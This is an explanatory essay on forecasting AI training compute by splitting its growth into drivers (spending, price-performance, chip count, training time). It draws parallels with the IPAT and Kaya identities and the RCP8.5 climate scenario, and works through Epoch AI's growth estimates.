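# Driver decomposition and upper bounds in forecasts of AI compute growth

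## Splitting compute growth into drivers: quantities and basic arithmetic

Driver decomposition is a way of forecasting a quantity by writing it as a product of other quantities, its drivers, and forecasting each separately. Environmental scientists have long split pollution and carbon emissions this way, using the IPAT and Kaya identities. In AI forecasts the quantity is usually compute, meaning the calculation that goes into AI models or the machinery available to do it. Models trained with more compute have generally performed better, so a forecast of compute is often the first step in forecasting what AI will be able to do. The usual drivers are the money developers spend, the computing power a dollar buys, the length of a training run, and how much performance developers get out of each calculation. A forecaster who multiplies the highest values that seem defensible for each driver gets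 an upper bound on compute instead of a best guess.

### What "compute" can mean

The *training compute* of a model is the total number of operations its developer performed to train it. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP by the estimate of Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development. Totals of that size come from many chips running for a long time:

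training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × duration

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a training run achieves. For example, 100,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, running at 40% of peak for 100 days, perform about 3.5×10²⁶ FLOP.

The *compute stock* is the combined computing power of all AI chips in existence, measured in operations per second. Forecasters usually express it in H100-equivalents, after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database converts other chips by comparing peak speeds on 8-bit numbers. A Google TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on that measure, so it counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chipmakers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.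 Chips take time to install, so only about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six.

Compute sold per quarter is the flow that adds to this stock. The two are easy to confuse. In early 2026 Epoch AI reported that "total available computing capacity" had grown 3.3× a year since 2022, but it had fitted that trend to quarterly sales.

These quantities grow at different rates. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) put growth at 5× a year since 2020 for the training compute of frontier language models, and at 2.5× a year since 2024 for newly sold compute. Newly sold compute had grown about 6× in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 came to market after the release of ChatGPT.

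Growth in the stock of compute lags growth in sales. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, while the amount of new compute installed was 2.7 times that of 2024. If the stock at the end of 2024 is one unit, tripling it took two new units in 2025. Additions in 2024 must then have been about 0.74 units, which leaves 0.26 at the end of 2023. On these figures, the stock nearly quadrupled in 2024. If additions grow 2.5× in 2026, the stock will grow about 2.7×. If additions kept growing at a steady rate for years, the stock's growth would settle at that rate too.

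Training compute has outgrown both, for several reasons. Part of the gap arises because the 5× is an average from 2020, while the 2.5× covers only the period since 2024. Training runs have also become longer. Epoch AI found that the time frontier language models spend in training has grown about 1.4× a year since 2020. Finally, a developer can take a larger share of the world's chips, though that share can't exceed 100%. OpenAI's computing power grew about 4× in 2025 while the world's grew 3×, which Epoch AI thinks brought OpenAI's share to between 10% and 15% of the compute in operation.

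Even the size of a developer's whole fleet is a poor guide to the size of one training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. In 2025 OpenAI split its capacity roughly evenly between inference (running finished models for users) and research and development. Experiments take up much of the research half. So a developer could grow its biggest run faster than its fleet for a while by moving chips from other work.

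### From dollars to operations to performance

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe two steps from investment to model performance. Price-performance converts an investment *i*, in dollars, into a budget *b* of operations. Algorithmic efficiency then converts that budget into performance *p*, meaning a directly measurable quantity such as the model's error on test data. They write these conversions as the functions b = f_h(i) and p = f_a(b), so p = f_a(f_h(i)).

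That is more general than a product, and forecasters get to a product by simplifying. Suppose that twice the money buys twice the operations. Then f_h is just a number of operations per dollar:

spending × price-performance = training compute

Suppose also that better algorithms have the same effect as extra compute, by the same multiple at every scale. Then there is a second product:

training compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency = effective compute

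*Effective compute* is the number of operations that a result would have required in a reference year. If better methods now let a developer reach the same result with a tenth of the operations, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP today has an effective compute of 10²⁶ FLOP. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a review of compute forecasting, frames this as how much better a FLOP in a given year is than a FLOP in 2020. The assumption about algorithms is the weaker of the two, since some improvements may help large models more than small ones. The multiplication also gives only effective compute, and ten times as much of it doesn't make a model ten times as good.

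For a fixed level of performance, the chain can at least be checked against prices. Pilz and colleagues report that training a program to classify photographs from the ImageNet collection with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of at least 200-fold. They also cite estimates that hardware price-performance doubled about every two years and that the compute needed for this accuracy halved every nine months. Over four years, these rates imply a factor of 4 from hardware and about 40 from algorithms, or about 160 together, which is reasonably close to the reported fall given how rough the inputs are.

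Epoch AI measures price-performance by dividing the combined peak speed of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them, in constant 2025 dollars. This measure has grown 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. It gives speed per dollar, but the formula above uses operations per dollar. To convert between them, a forecaster multiplies speed per dollar by the seconds a chip works over its life and by its utilisation. If neither changes from year to year, operations per dollar grow at the same rate as speed per dollar. The measure also leaves out servers, buildings and electricity, whose costs may not fall at the same pace as the price of computing power.

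### Growth factors multiply

A growth factor is the number by which a quantity is multiplied in a year. If compute C equals spending S times price-performance P in every year, then dividing one year by the year before gives

C₂/C₁ = (S₂/S₁) × (P₂/P₁)

When a quantity is the product of several drivers, its growth factor is the product of their growth factors. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, which is why forecasters like to express growth in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year, which can be added across drivers. Adding percentage growth rates gives the wrong total. For example, 250% and 49% add up to 299%, or about 4×, but the combined growth is 3.5 × 1.49, or about 5.2×.

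The figures in that example are real. Epoch AI gives 3.5× a year for the growth of training costs and 1.49× for price-performance.

| | Growth factor per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cost | 3.5× | 0.54 | 6.6 months |
| Price-performance | 1.49× | 0.17 | 21 months |
| Product of the two | 5.2× | 0.72 | 5.0 months |
| Training compute, as measured | 5× | 0.70 | 5.2 months |

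Repeating the multiplication with the two ends of the price-performance interval gives 4.8× to 5.8×, which is within Epoch AI's 90% interval of 4× to 6× for training compute growth.

The agreement is some evidence that the measurements are roughly consistent. If cost means dollars spent on operations, and price-performance means operations per dollar, their product equals training compute by definition, so any mismatch has to come from the measurements. The measurements are not fully independent, though, because estimates of training cost usually start from the hardware a run used. They also cover different periods: compute since 2020, price-performance since 2023, and cost over no stated period. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the hardware and energy cost of frontier training runs had grown only 2.4× a year since 2016. Multiplied by 1.49, that gives 3.6×, well short of 5×. A forecaster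 who combines drivers from different periods can easily get a growth rate that doesn't describe any actual period.

A decomposition can also go wrong by counting a driver twice. Training runs have been getting 1.4× longer each year, but a longer run costs more, so the growth in training cost already includes this. Multiplying by duration as a third factor would wrongly raise the total to 7.3×. Duration is a separate driver only in a decomposition that starts from the number of chips, or from what the developer paid to buy them.

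Small errors in an annual growth factor also compound. Over five years, compute grows about 3,800-fold at 5.2× a year and about 3,100-fold at 5×, a difference that hardly matters. At 4× and 6×, the ends of the interval, it grows about 1,000-fold and 7,800-fold.

### Why split the trend at all

A forecaster could instead extrapolate total training compute directly, without splitting it into drivers. This needs only one data series and one growth rate, and it avoids errors from combining mismatched estimates. In 2024 Epoch AI recommended the historical growth rate of 4–5× a year as a baseline for forecasts, before any adjustment for bottlenecks or speed-ups.

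Splitting compute growth into drivers lets a forecast account for differences between them that a single trend line can't represent. The drivers won't all stop growing at the same time or for the same reason. Spending is limited by what investors and economies can supply. For the length of training runs, Epoch AI argues that going beyond about nine months is not worthwhile, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. Financial reports contain a lot of information about chip sales, whereas forecasters have to infer progress in algorithms from how models perform. Governments can also influence some drivers more easily than others. Export controls limit the chips a country's developers can buy, but they do little to stop those developers from learning a better training method.

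In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, drafted a report on when somebody could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, Cotra multiplied three curves that each grew exponentially and then levelled off. Computation per dollar would double every 2.5 years until it had gained six orders of magnitude. Spending on a single training run could rise to 1% of the GDP of the largest country. Algorithmic progress would halve the compute required every two to three years, up to a total gain of one to five orders of magnitude. A reader who disagreed with one of these ceilings could change it without changing the others.

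In 2022 Epoch AI chose to extrapolate 70 years of training compute as a single series rather than split it into price and spending. Training compute had been doubling about every six months since 2010, after decades of doubling about every 20 months. Epoch projected that growth would eventually slow to something like the earlier rate. To estimate when, it had to ask how long spending could outgrow the economy, which depended on how quickly computation got cheaper. The fast trend had about 8 years left if the cost of computation took 12 years to fall tenfold, and about 18 if it took 4 years and specialised chips helped. Considering price and spending seems hard to avoid for anyone who extrapolates a whole trend and also wants to say when it ends.

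The projection left out the drivers, but it was still too low for 2025. The top of its range was about 1.4×10²⁶ FLOP, and Grok 4 used more than three times that.

### What an upper bound is for

Some decisions, such as where to set a compute threshold in regulation, depend more on the fastest plausible growth in compute than on the most likely growth. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, because it presumes that such models may pose systemic risks. Within about a year, Grok 4 had been trained with fifty times that amount.

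A regulator in mid-2025 who wanted rules in place before anyone trained a model with 10²⁸ FLOP, twenty times the compute of Grok 4, would have had about 22 months if compute grew 5× a year, 26 months at 4×, and 20 months at 6×. A regulator who planned for 22 months would be late if growth were faster than 5×, so the earliest credible date is the one to plan for.

Still, 6× is a poor upper bound, because it's the top of an interval around past growth and future growth could be faster. To set an upper bound, a forecaster has to estimate how much money a developer could raise, how many chips factories could make, and how much electricity would be available. Epoch AI took this approach in 2024, estimating the supply behind each bottleneck and the largest training run it would allow, for runs of two to nine months. When every run needs all of these inputs, the one that allows the smallest run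 sets the limit.

Bounds on the number of developers above a compute threshold also matter, because a fixed threshold gets cheaper to cross over time. If price-performance grows 49% a year, the chips for a training run of a given size cost about a third less each year. A regulator can't use a bound on the largest run to estimate how many smaller developers will have passed 10²⁵ FLOP by a given date. That estimate requires a forecast of what those developers can spend.

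## The IPAT and Kaya identities

Environmental scientists began expressing pollution as a set of drivers multiplied together around 1970, while arguing about its causes. The biologist Barry Commoner attributed 95% of the problem to technologies that industry had adopted since the Second World War, and held that population growth and rising affluence contributed little. Paul Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford, and John Holdren, then a doctoral student there, replied that population, affluence and technology all mattered.

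Both sides used the same equation. In April 1971 Commoner and two co-authors published it as

pollution = population × (production ÷ population) × (pollution ÷ production)

Later that year, in a critique of Commoner's book *The Closing Circle*, Ehrlich and Holdren shortened it to

I = P × A × T

The IPAT identity, I = P × A × T, states that environmental impact (I) equals population (P) times affluence (A, production or consumption per person) times technology (T, impact per unit of production). In *A Brief History of “IPAT”*, Holdren (2018), who was a party to the dispute with Commoner, compares Commoner's discovery to noticing that national income equals population times income per person. The comparison also applies to IPAT, which is true by definition.

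Ehrlich and Holdren wanted the equation to show that the effect of a change in one factor depends on the size of the others. Suppose pollution per unit of production doubles in two societies, one with twice the population and twice the affluence of the other. The larger, richer society then adds four times as much pollution. Population and affluence therefore matter even when they aren't growing. Calculating a figure like Commoner's 95% also requires a rule for dividing the growth of a product among its factors, which the equation doesn't supply.

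*The IPAT Equation and Its Variants* (Chertow, 2000) describes how environmentalists first used IPAT to find the most damaging factor and later came to see technology as a possible offset to population and affluence.

### Four factors for carbon dioxide

The Japanese energy economist Yoichi Kaya gave his name to a version for carbon dioxide, which splits technology into two factors:

CO₂ emissions = population × (GDP ÷ population) × (energy ÷ GDP) × (CO₂ ÷ energy)

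The third factor is the *energy intensity* of the economy and the fourth is the *carbon intensity* of its energy. Multiplying people × dollars per person × kilowatt-hours per dollar × kilograms per kilowatt-hour gives kilograms. With rough present-day values, 8 billion people × $13,000 × 1.7 kWh × 0.21 kg comes to about 37 billion tonnes of CO₂ a year.

Growth factors multiply here as they do for compute. The computer scientist Lieven Eeckhout reports in *Big Tech* (2026) that world population has grown 0.9% a year since 2019 and GDP per person 1.2%, while energy intensity has fallen 1.0% a year and carbon intensity 0.7%. The product is 1.009 × 1.012 × 0.990 × 0.993 ≈ 1.004, so emissions grow about 0.4% a year. If energy intensity fell 2% a year instead, emissions would fall about 0.6% a year.

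The scenarios that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) relies on use the identity less directly. They start from storylines, such as the five Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), which set out how population and GDP might develop. Integrated assessment models, which simulate the economy and its energy system, then calculate energy use and emissions. The first two Kaya factors are therefore mostly inputs, and the last two are mostly outputs.

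Analysts also apply the identity to finished scenarios to find out why one has higher emissions than another. Koomey, in *State-of-the-art decomposition tools to help integrated assessment modelers*, argues that four factors are too few for this. An expanded version, developed by Holmes Hummel at Stanford, separates losses in energy supply, the fossil share of energy, the carbon content of fossil fuels, and the amount of carbon captured and stored. A fall in "carbon intensity" could come from any of the last three.

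Very different drivers can multiply to the same total, so the total alone doesn't show which drivers produced it. *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) reports that modelling teams got similar emissions from a fragmented world (SSP3) and from a fast-growing one that runs on fossil fuels (SSP5).

### Bookkeeping without a theory

The Kaya identity, like any identity, is always true, because it "cancels down to C=C" (Gudipudi, Rybski and colleagues, 2017, *The efficient, the intensive, and the productive*). If emissions in 2040 turn out to be half of what someone used it to forecast, the equation will still hold, but at least one of the numbers the forecaster put into it will have been wrong.

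For the same reason, a forecaster can insert any quantity into the identity and cancel it out. For example, world emissions equal the number of bicycles times emissions per bicycle, but nobody could forecast emissions per bicycle without forecasting emissions first. Logically, GDP is as arbitrary a choice for the Kaya identity as bicycles would be. It is useful because statisticians measure it separately, economists have some idea what makes it grow, and energy use has tended to move with it. Someone who doubts these empirical judgements can drop GDP and write emissions as population × energy per person × CO₂ per unit of energy.

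Gudipudi and colleagues did both in a study of 61 cities. In rich countries, emissions rose with population to the power 0.87, so a city with twice the people emitted about 1.8 times as much. Using the version with GDP, they traced this less-than-proportional rise to carbon intensity. The result without GDP was consistent with this, since energy use rose almost exactly in line with population.

Checking that the links multiply to the total is still useful for catching mistakes. When Gudipudi and colleagues estimated each link for all 61 cities by ordinary regression, the exponents multiplied to 0.42, while the direct estimate for emissions and population was 0.80. They then switched to a regression method that guarantees the two will match, so the match is not evidence about cities.

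### Objections to the identities

The oldest complaint is that multiplying factors treats them as independent. *Past production constrains current energy demands* (2020) objects that the Kaya identity, because it is only mathematical, doesn't directly allow for interactions between its terms. Holdren answers that the original critique of Commoner had already acknowledged that the factors aren't independent. Ehrlich and Holdren briefly assumed independence because it was the simplest case and the most favourable to Commoner, and they told readers that the assumption was false.

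I think the reply succeeds as a defence of the equation but not of how people use it.

The identity holds however the factors interact, but a forecaster who changes one factor and holds the others fixed will miss those interactions. Casey and Galor (2017), in *Is faster economic growth compatible with reductions in carbon emissions?*, give an example from a model of Nigeria's economy and population. Moving from the United Nations' medium fertility projection to its low one cut emissions in 2100 by 35% and raised income per person by 15%. A forecaster who lowered only the population term would have missed the rise in income.

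Another objection, made by Kemp-Benedict (2012) in *Confronting the Kaya Identity with Investment and Capital Stocks*, is that the Kaya identity has no term for how fast a country replaces its power stations and factories, which last for decades. Kemp-Benedict imagines a country that wants to cut emissions by 80% between 2010 and 2050 while emissions per dollar of GDP fall to a tenth. By the identity, the country's GDP can double, growing about 1.7% a year, however slowly it replaces them.

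Kemp-Benedict therefore wrote emissions as the sum of those from running existing equipment, from consumption and from investment, and fitted the formula to US data. In the fitted model, equipment wears out or is retired at 3.7% a year. In one scenario the economy grows 3.1% a year, and the emissions intensity of new equipment and of consumption falls tenfold by 2030 and tenfold again by 2050. If the whole economy had that intensity, emissions in 2050 would be about 3% of their 2010 level. In Kemp-Benedict's calculation they are still 30% of their 1990 level, largely because old equipment is still running. Retiring equipment at 10% a year lowers them to 14%, but the country then has to invest 27% of its output instead of 14%. The formula is more realistic but no longer a simple product, and Kemp-Benedict concedes that it suits quick estimates less well.

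A statistical objection is that IPAT fixes every exponent at one, so that 1% more people always means 1% more impact. In 1994 Thomas Dietz and Eugene Rosa proposed a regression version, STIRPAT, which estimates the exponents from data:

I = a × Pᵇ × Aᶜ × Tᵈ × e

Here a is a constant and e is the error. The exponents are elasticities, so b is the percentage change in impact that goes with a 1% change in population. Casey and Galor used yearly changes across countries between 1950 and 2010 to estimate elasticities of 1.364 for population and 0.203 for income per person.

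These numbers are consistent with IPAT. If T means impact per unit of production, then doubling production with T fixed must double the impact. Casey and Galor's regression doesn't hold T fixed in that sense, so its income elasticity includes the effect of any tendency of growing economies to use cleaner energy or less energy per dollar. They note that studies that add energy intensity to the regression find more similar elasticities for population and income. STIRPAT can estimate how impact tends to change when income rises and technology is free to change with it, which IPAT doesn't specify.

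The regression makes assumptions of its own. *Nonparametric approaches for analyzing carbon emission* (Ma, Liu and Wang, 2023) lists fixed exponents, a straight-line relation between logarithms, and explanatory variables that move together, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate. On data from ten Chinese cities, a neural network predicted emissions in 2018 and 2019 better than the regression did, though this was a small test. Casey and Galor add that the regression can't show how the explanatory variables affect one another, so they needed the model of Nigeria.

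### Checking scenarios factor by factor

The identity is most useful after a forecast has failed. In *IPCC baseline scenarios have over-projected CO2 emissions and economic growth*, Burgess, Ritchie and colleagues (2020) compared the growth rates in the IPCC's baseline scenarios for 2005 to 2020 with the actual rates from 2005 to 2017. These scenarios leave out climate policy. Emissions grew more slowly than in 83% of the baselines from the IPCC's fifth assessment and 73% of the newer SSP baselines.

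| Kaya factor | Baselines compared with 2005–2017 outcomes |
|---|---|
| Population | Accurate, within a narrow range of projections |
| GDP per person | Too high in most regions; the main source of error |
| Energy intensity | About right globally, with regional errors in both directions |
| Carbon intensity | Slightly too high in most regions |

The financial crisis explains part of the GDP error. Leaving out 2008 and 2009 nearly removes the error for the rich countries of the OECD, but not for developing regions, where projected growth was often one to three percentage points a year too high. Some of the regional errors in energy intensity seem to result from these GDP errors. GDP is the denominator of energy intensity, so a forecaster who overestimates GDP but gets energy use right will underestimate energy intensity by the same factor.

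The factor that caused past forecast errors may not be the one that causes future errors. When Burgess and colleagues compared the baselines with the International Energy Agency's projections to 2040, much of the gap came from carbon intensity, because the baselines had more coal and more expensive solar power. Lost growth is also hard to recover. If a region's growth falls short of projections by one percentage point a year for 15 years, it has to exceed its projected rate by 0.75 points a year for the next 20 years to catch up.

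### RCP8.5: a high scenario that people read as a forecast

RCP8.5 was the highest of four emissions pathways in the IPCC's fifth assessment. The 8.5 is the extra heating it reaches in 2100, in watts per square metre. In this pathway, emissions triple over the century and coal use rises fivefold. Hausfather, Peters and Forster write in *On the death of RCP8.5* that it was at around the 90th percentile of the baselines available when researchers chose it, but that many people came to present it as "business as usual". They blame this partly on poor communication between the researchers who build scenarios and the climate scientists who use them.

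The misreading was partly excusable. Burgess and colleagues point out that RCP8.5 was the closest of the four pathways to the median baseline in the fifth assessment. Someone who had to choose a scenario without climate policy from those four could reasonably have picked it.

Critics challenged RCP8.5's assumptions about the drivers of emissions. In 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal for the scenario. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters urged researchers to stop treating RCP8.5 as the most likely outcome. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues disagreed, arguing that cumulative emissions up to 2050 would track RCP8.5 more closely than the other pathways. Burgess and colleagues replied that this result depends on much higher land-use emissions than in any of the SSPs.

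In April 2026 the group that designs scenarios for climate models dropped that emissions level. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, call it implausible, citing cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent emissions. President Trump took this as an admission that the IPCC's projections had been wrong. RealClimate (2026), a blog by climate scientists, replied that researchers had planned the replacement for years, as they do for each new round of modelling.

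In the new top scenario, CO₂ emissions from 2024 to 2100 total about 3,820 billion tonnes, half as much as in SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5. Hausfather estimates that real progress accounts for about 0.7°C of the 1.7°C difference in warming between SSP5-8.5 and current policies, and attributes the rest to SSP5-8.5 having always been unlikely.

Emissions have stayed below RCP8.5, so it has held so far as an upper bound, although it failed as a forecast, which its designers hadn't meant it to be. But a scenario with extreme drivers can contradict itself even when it is used only as a bound. Burgess and colleagues note that SSP5-8.5 makes today's developing regions richer by 2100 than rich regions are now, while other studies project that so much heating would leave many of those same regions uninhabitable. The new top scenario has the same problem, because Van Vuuren and colleagues assume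 that climate change does no damage to the economy. They set the scenario "as high as plausible", but they describe plausibility as a subjective judgement and attach no probability to the scenario.

### The matching identity for AI compute

For the training compute of all developers in a year, an identity with the same structure as Kaya's is

C = N × (S ÷ N) × (Q ÷ S) × (C ÷ Q)

N is the number of developers, S is what they spend on chip time for training, Q is the number of operations those chips could perform at peak speed in that time, and C is the number they actually perform.

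| Kaya factor | Compute factor | Unit of the compute factor |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Number of developers | developers |
| GDP per person | Spending per developer | dollars per developer |
| Energy per dollar of GDP | Peak operations per dollar | FLOP per dollar |
| CO₂ per unit of energy | Utilisation | operations performed per operation available |

For a single training run, N is 1 and the first factor drops out. In the earlier example, 100,000 chips run for 100 days. If an hour on one chip costs $2, spending is $480 million and a dollar buys 1.8×10¹⁸ peak operations. At 40% utilisation, the product is 3.5×10²⁶ FLOP, the same as before. Duration is not a separate factor because S already includes it.

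The accounting in these identities applies fully to AI compute, including the way an error in one factor causes an error in another. If a forecaster overestimates the cost of a past run, the estimate of operations per dollar is too low by the same factor. Kemp-Benedict's objection also applies, because developers train on chips they bought in earlier years as well as on the latest ones.

Forecasters can choose the factors just as freely. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) leaves money out and writes training compute as energy times operations per unit of energy. In its current-trends scenario, compute grows about 80,000-fold between 2026 and 2035. If energy use grows 100-fold to 1,000-fold, efficiency must rise by the remaining factor of 80 to 800. This decomposition is useful for studying power supply, but it can't show whether anyone would pay for the training run.

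The comparison is weaker in other respects. The factors in the Kaya identity change by about 1% a year, while spending on frontier training runs has more than tripled annually, so errors in an AI forecast become large much sooner. Statistical agencies measure population and GDP, but outsiders often have to estimate a developer's spending and the utilisation it achieved. The Kaya identity covers total world emissions, whereas AI forecasts often concern the largest single training run, which depends on one company's decisions.

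Better technology lowers emissions, but better chips raise compute. The high end of a climate forecast therefore combines rapid economic growth with slow technical progress, while an upper bound on compute combines high spending with fast progress. High spending and fast progress may well occur together, since *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes a cycle in which more capable systems attract more investment.

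Effective compute needs a further factor, the gain in algorithmic efficiency, which has no counterpart in Kaya's identity. It resembles the T in IPAT, which researchers calculate by dividing impact by population and affluence when they don't measure it separately. If a forecaster also calculates algorithmic progress as a remainder, the result will include the errors in every other measurement.

Kaya's own drivers do not predict computing well either. *Data centre energy demand projections within shared socioeconomic pathways* (Fan, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) projected the electricity use of the world's data centres under all five SSPs. It based the lower bound on 2010–2017, when efficiency gains kept consumption nearly flat, and the upper bound on 2020–2024, when demand grew faster than efficiency. Projected electricity use in 2050 ranged from 1,800 to 5,000 terawatt-hours, and the choice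 of period affected it more than the choice of SSP.

### Energy per dollar at large technology companies

Eeckhout applied one Kaya factor, energy intensity, to the computing industry, using company revenue in place of GDP for Microsoft, Apple, Amazon, Google and Meta.

| Five companies together | 2019 | 2025 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, billion dollars | 899 | 1,964 | 13.9% |
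| Electricity, terawatt-hours | 41.5 | 157.8 | 24.9% |
| Electricity per dollar of revenue, kWh | 0.046 | 0.080 | 9.6% |

Electricity per dollar rose by about 74% in six years, while the energy intensity of the world economy fell by 1% a year. (The paper gives the rise as 174%, but that is the 2025 value as a percentage of the 2019 value.) Amazon's electricity use and all the electricity figures for 2025 are less certain, because Eeckhout estimated them with an AI search tool. Without Amazon and 2025, the remaining figures still give a rise of about 9% a year.

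Eeckhout's reading of the trend as falling productivity is harder to accept. Revenue differs from GDP because it includes the cost of everything a company buys from others. The companies also sell phones, groceries and advertising, so their electricity use per dollar can rise just because data centres become a larger part of the business. Apple runs far fewer data centres, and its electricity use per dollar rose only 1.5% a year. Eeckhout also notes that the companies' combined profits grew faster than their electricity use.

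Inserting one more factor shows what the ratio conceals:

electricity ÷ revenue = (operations ÷ revenue) × (electricity ÷ operations)

For example, if electricity per operation fell 20% a year, operations per dollar of revenue would have had to rise about 37% a year to produce the 9.6% increase. The companies' energy intensity could therefore rise even as their chips got more efficient every year.

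## Measuring each driver and dividing the growth between them

An identity for training compute is true whatever the growth rates of its drivers, so a forecaster has to measure those rates. Epoch AI measured growth in the peak speed of each chip, the number of chips, and the length of the training run. If utilisation stays constant, multiplying the growth factors of these three drivers gives the growth factor of training compute.

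### Fitting a trend to each driver

Epoch AI started from its database of notable AI models and kept those published since 2018 that were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. It dropped models made by training an existing model further, which left 63.

Measuring chip speed took some judgement because speed depends on the number format. A chip can perform more operations per second on 16-bit numbers than on 32-bit ones, often several times more. When Epoch AI knew which format a developer had used, it took the chip's peak speed for that format. Otherwise, it usually assumed 16-bit numbers if the chip ran faster with them. Some of the measured growth in chip speed may therefore come from developers switching to shorter number formats on the same chips.

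For each driver, Epoch AI then fitted a log-linear trend, which is a straight line through the logarithms of the data:

ln(driver) = a + b × year

A slope of b means growth by a factor of eᵇ a year, so a slope of 0.344 means growth of 1.41× a year. Epoch AI used bootstrapping to find out how much each slope depended on particular models. It drew 500 random samples from its list, allowing a sample to include one model twice and miss another, and refitted the lines each time.

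| Growth per year | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed per chip | 1.36× | 1.41× | 1.48× |
| Number of chips | 1.50× | 1.69× | 1.91× |
| Training time | 1.37× | 1.53× | 1.71× |
| Training compute, fitted directly | 3.74× | 4.17× | 4.62× |

These ranges cover 80% of the samples, so they aren't directly comparable with 90% intervals. The training time figure is higher than the 1.4× a year that Epoch AI found for frontier language models, but that estimate used 38 models released after 2020, each among the five largest when it was released.

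Chip speed jumps when a new generation arrives, so a straight line may not describe it well. Epoch AI also fitted a stepped trend, and the total growth it showed didn't differ significantly from the straight line's (p = 0.79). This is weak evidence for the straight line, because only a few chip generations have come out since 2018 and a test on so few could miss a sizeable difference.

### From growth factors to shares

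To divide the growth between the drivers, Epoch AI takes the logarithm of each growth factor as a fraction of the total:

share of a driver = ln(its growth factor) ÷ sum of ln(growth factor) over all drivers

The natural logarithms of 1.41, 1.69 and 1.53 are 0.344, 0.525 and 0.425, which sum to 1.294. Measured in orders of magnitude, chip speed accounts for about 27% of the growth, the number of chips for 41%, and training time for 33% (the total is 101% because of rounding). If compute grew 1,000-fold at these relative rates, roughly a factor of 16 would come from more chips, 10 from longer runs and 6 from faster chips.

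More chips and longer runs both cost money, and together they account for nearly three quarters of the growth. That fits Epoch AI's separate statement that most of the growth in training compute since 2010 came from higher spending.

The three median growth factors in the table, however, multiply to only 3.65× a year, while training compute grew 4.17× a year. Over five years, those rates give about 640-fold and 1,260-fold growth. Epoch AI attributes the discrepancy to missing data. If every model had a value for every driver, the log-linear slopes would add up exactly to the slope of the product. But one developer may disclose which chips it used and not how many, while another discloses only how long training took, so each driver's trend line is fitted to a different set of models.

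Epoch AI checked this by multiplying the drivers together for each model with data on all three, then fitting a trend to the products. The products grew 4.27× a year, which isn't significantly different from 4.17×. The check is partly circular, because Epoch AI calculates the training compute of some models from these same hardware details.

The discrepancy doesn't appear in the shares because each share is a driver's logarithm divided by the sum of all the drivers' logarithms, so the shares always total 100%. Dividing by the logarithm of 4.17 instead gives 24% for chip speed, 37% for the number of chips and 30% for training time, with 9% left over.

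Rising utilisation is a doubtful explanation for the remainder, partly because the 4.27× product reaches the measured growth without it. Epoch AI had utilisation estimates for only 22 models, which showed growth of 1.1× a year (90% confidence interval 1.0× to 1.2×). Including utilisation would have attributed about 7% of the growth to it, but Epoch AI left it out because the data were poor and the effect was small. Growth of 1.1× a year also couldn't last long, since it would take utilisation from 40% to 100% in less than ten years.

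The results changed little when Epoch AI used the 5 or 15 largest models at each date instead of 10. The biggest change was in the top-5 sample, where the number of chips accounted for 48% of the growth instead of 40%. Starting in 2017 or 2019 also gave similar results, except that chip speed grew 1.6× a year from 2017 instead of 1.41×. This difference matters more for a forecast than for a description of the past, because over five years chip speed would grow about 10× at the higher rate and less than 6× at the lower one.

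The shares are also less certain than their two digits suggest. With the other drivers at their medians, the share due to growth in the number of chips is 35% if that growth is at its 10th percentile and 46% if it is at its 90th. The number of chips is probably the largest driver, but at the 10th percentile training time contributes slightly more.

### The same question for AI supercomputers

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* decomposes growth in the peak speed of the machines that developers train on, which leaves out training time and utilisation. It fits trends to 57 systems that began operating between 2019 and early 2025 and ranked among the world's ten fastest at the time. Speed on 16-bit numbers grew 2.5× a year. The number of chips grew 1.6× a year (90% interval 1.5× to 1.8×) and speed per chip also grew 1.6× (1.5× to 1.7×), so each accounts for half of the growth.

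Comparing the record holders at the two ends of the period gives the same split. In January 2019 the leading machine was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, with 27,648 Nvidia V100 chips. In March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 H100s and H200s. Colossus had 7.2 times as many chips, each about 8 times as fast, which made it about 57 times as fast overall. Over just more than six years, that is only 1.9× a year. This is lower than the rate from the line fitted to 57 machines because Summit was unusually fast for its time, which affects a comparison of two machines much more than it affects the line.

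In Epoch AI's data on models, growth in chip speed and in the number of chips multiplies to about 2.4× a year, close to the 2.5× for supercomputers. But the number of chips accounts for 60% of that growth, compared with half for supercomputers. The reason isn't clear, though Google's own chips may be part of it, since their speed has risen more slowly than Nvidia's. Google trained many of the largest models on its own chips, but it publishes little about its machines, so the supercomputer data include few of them.

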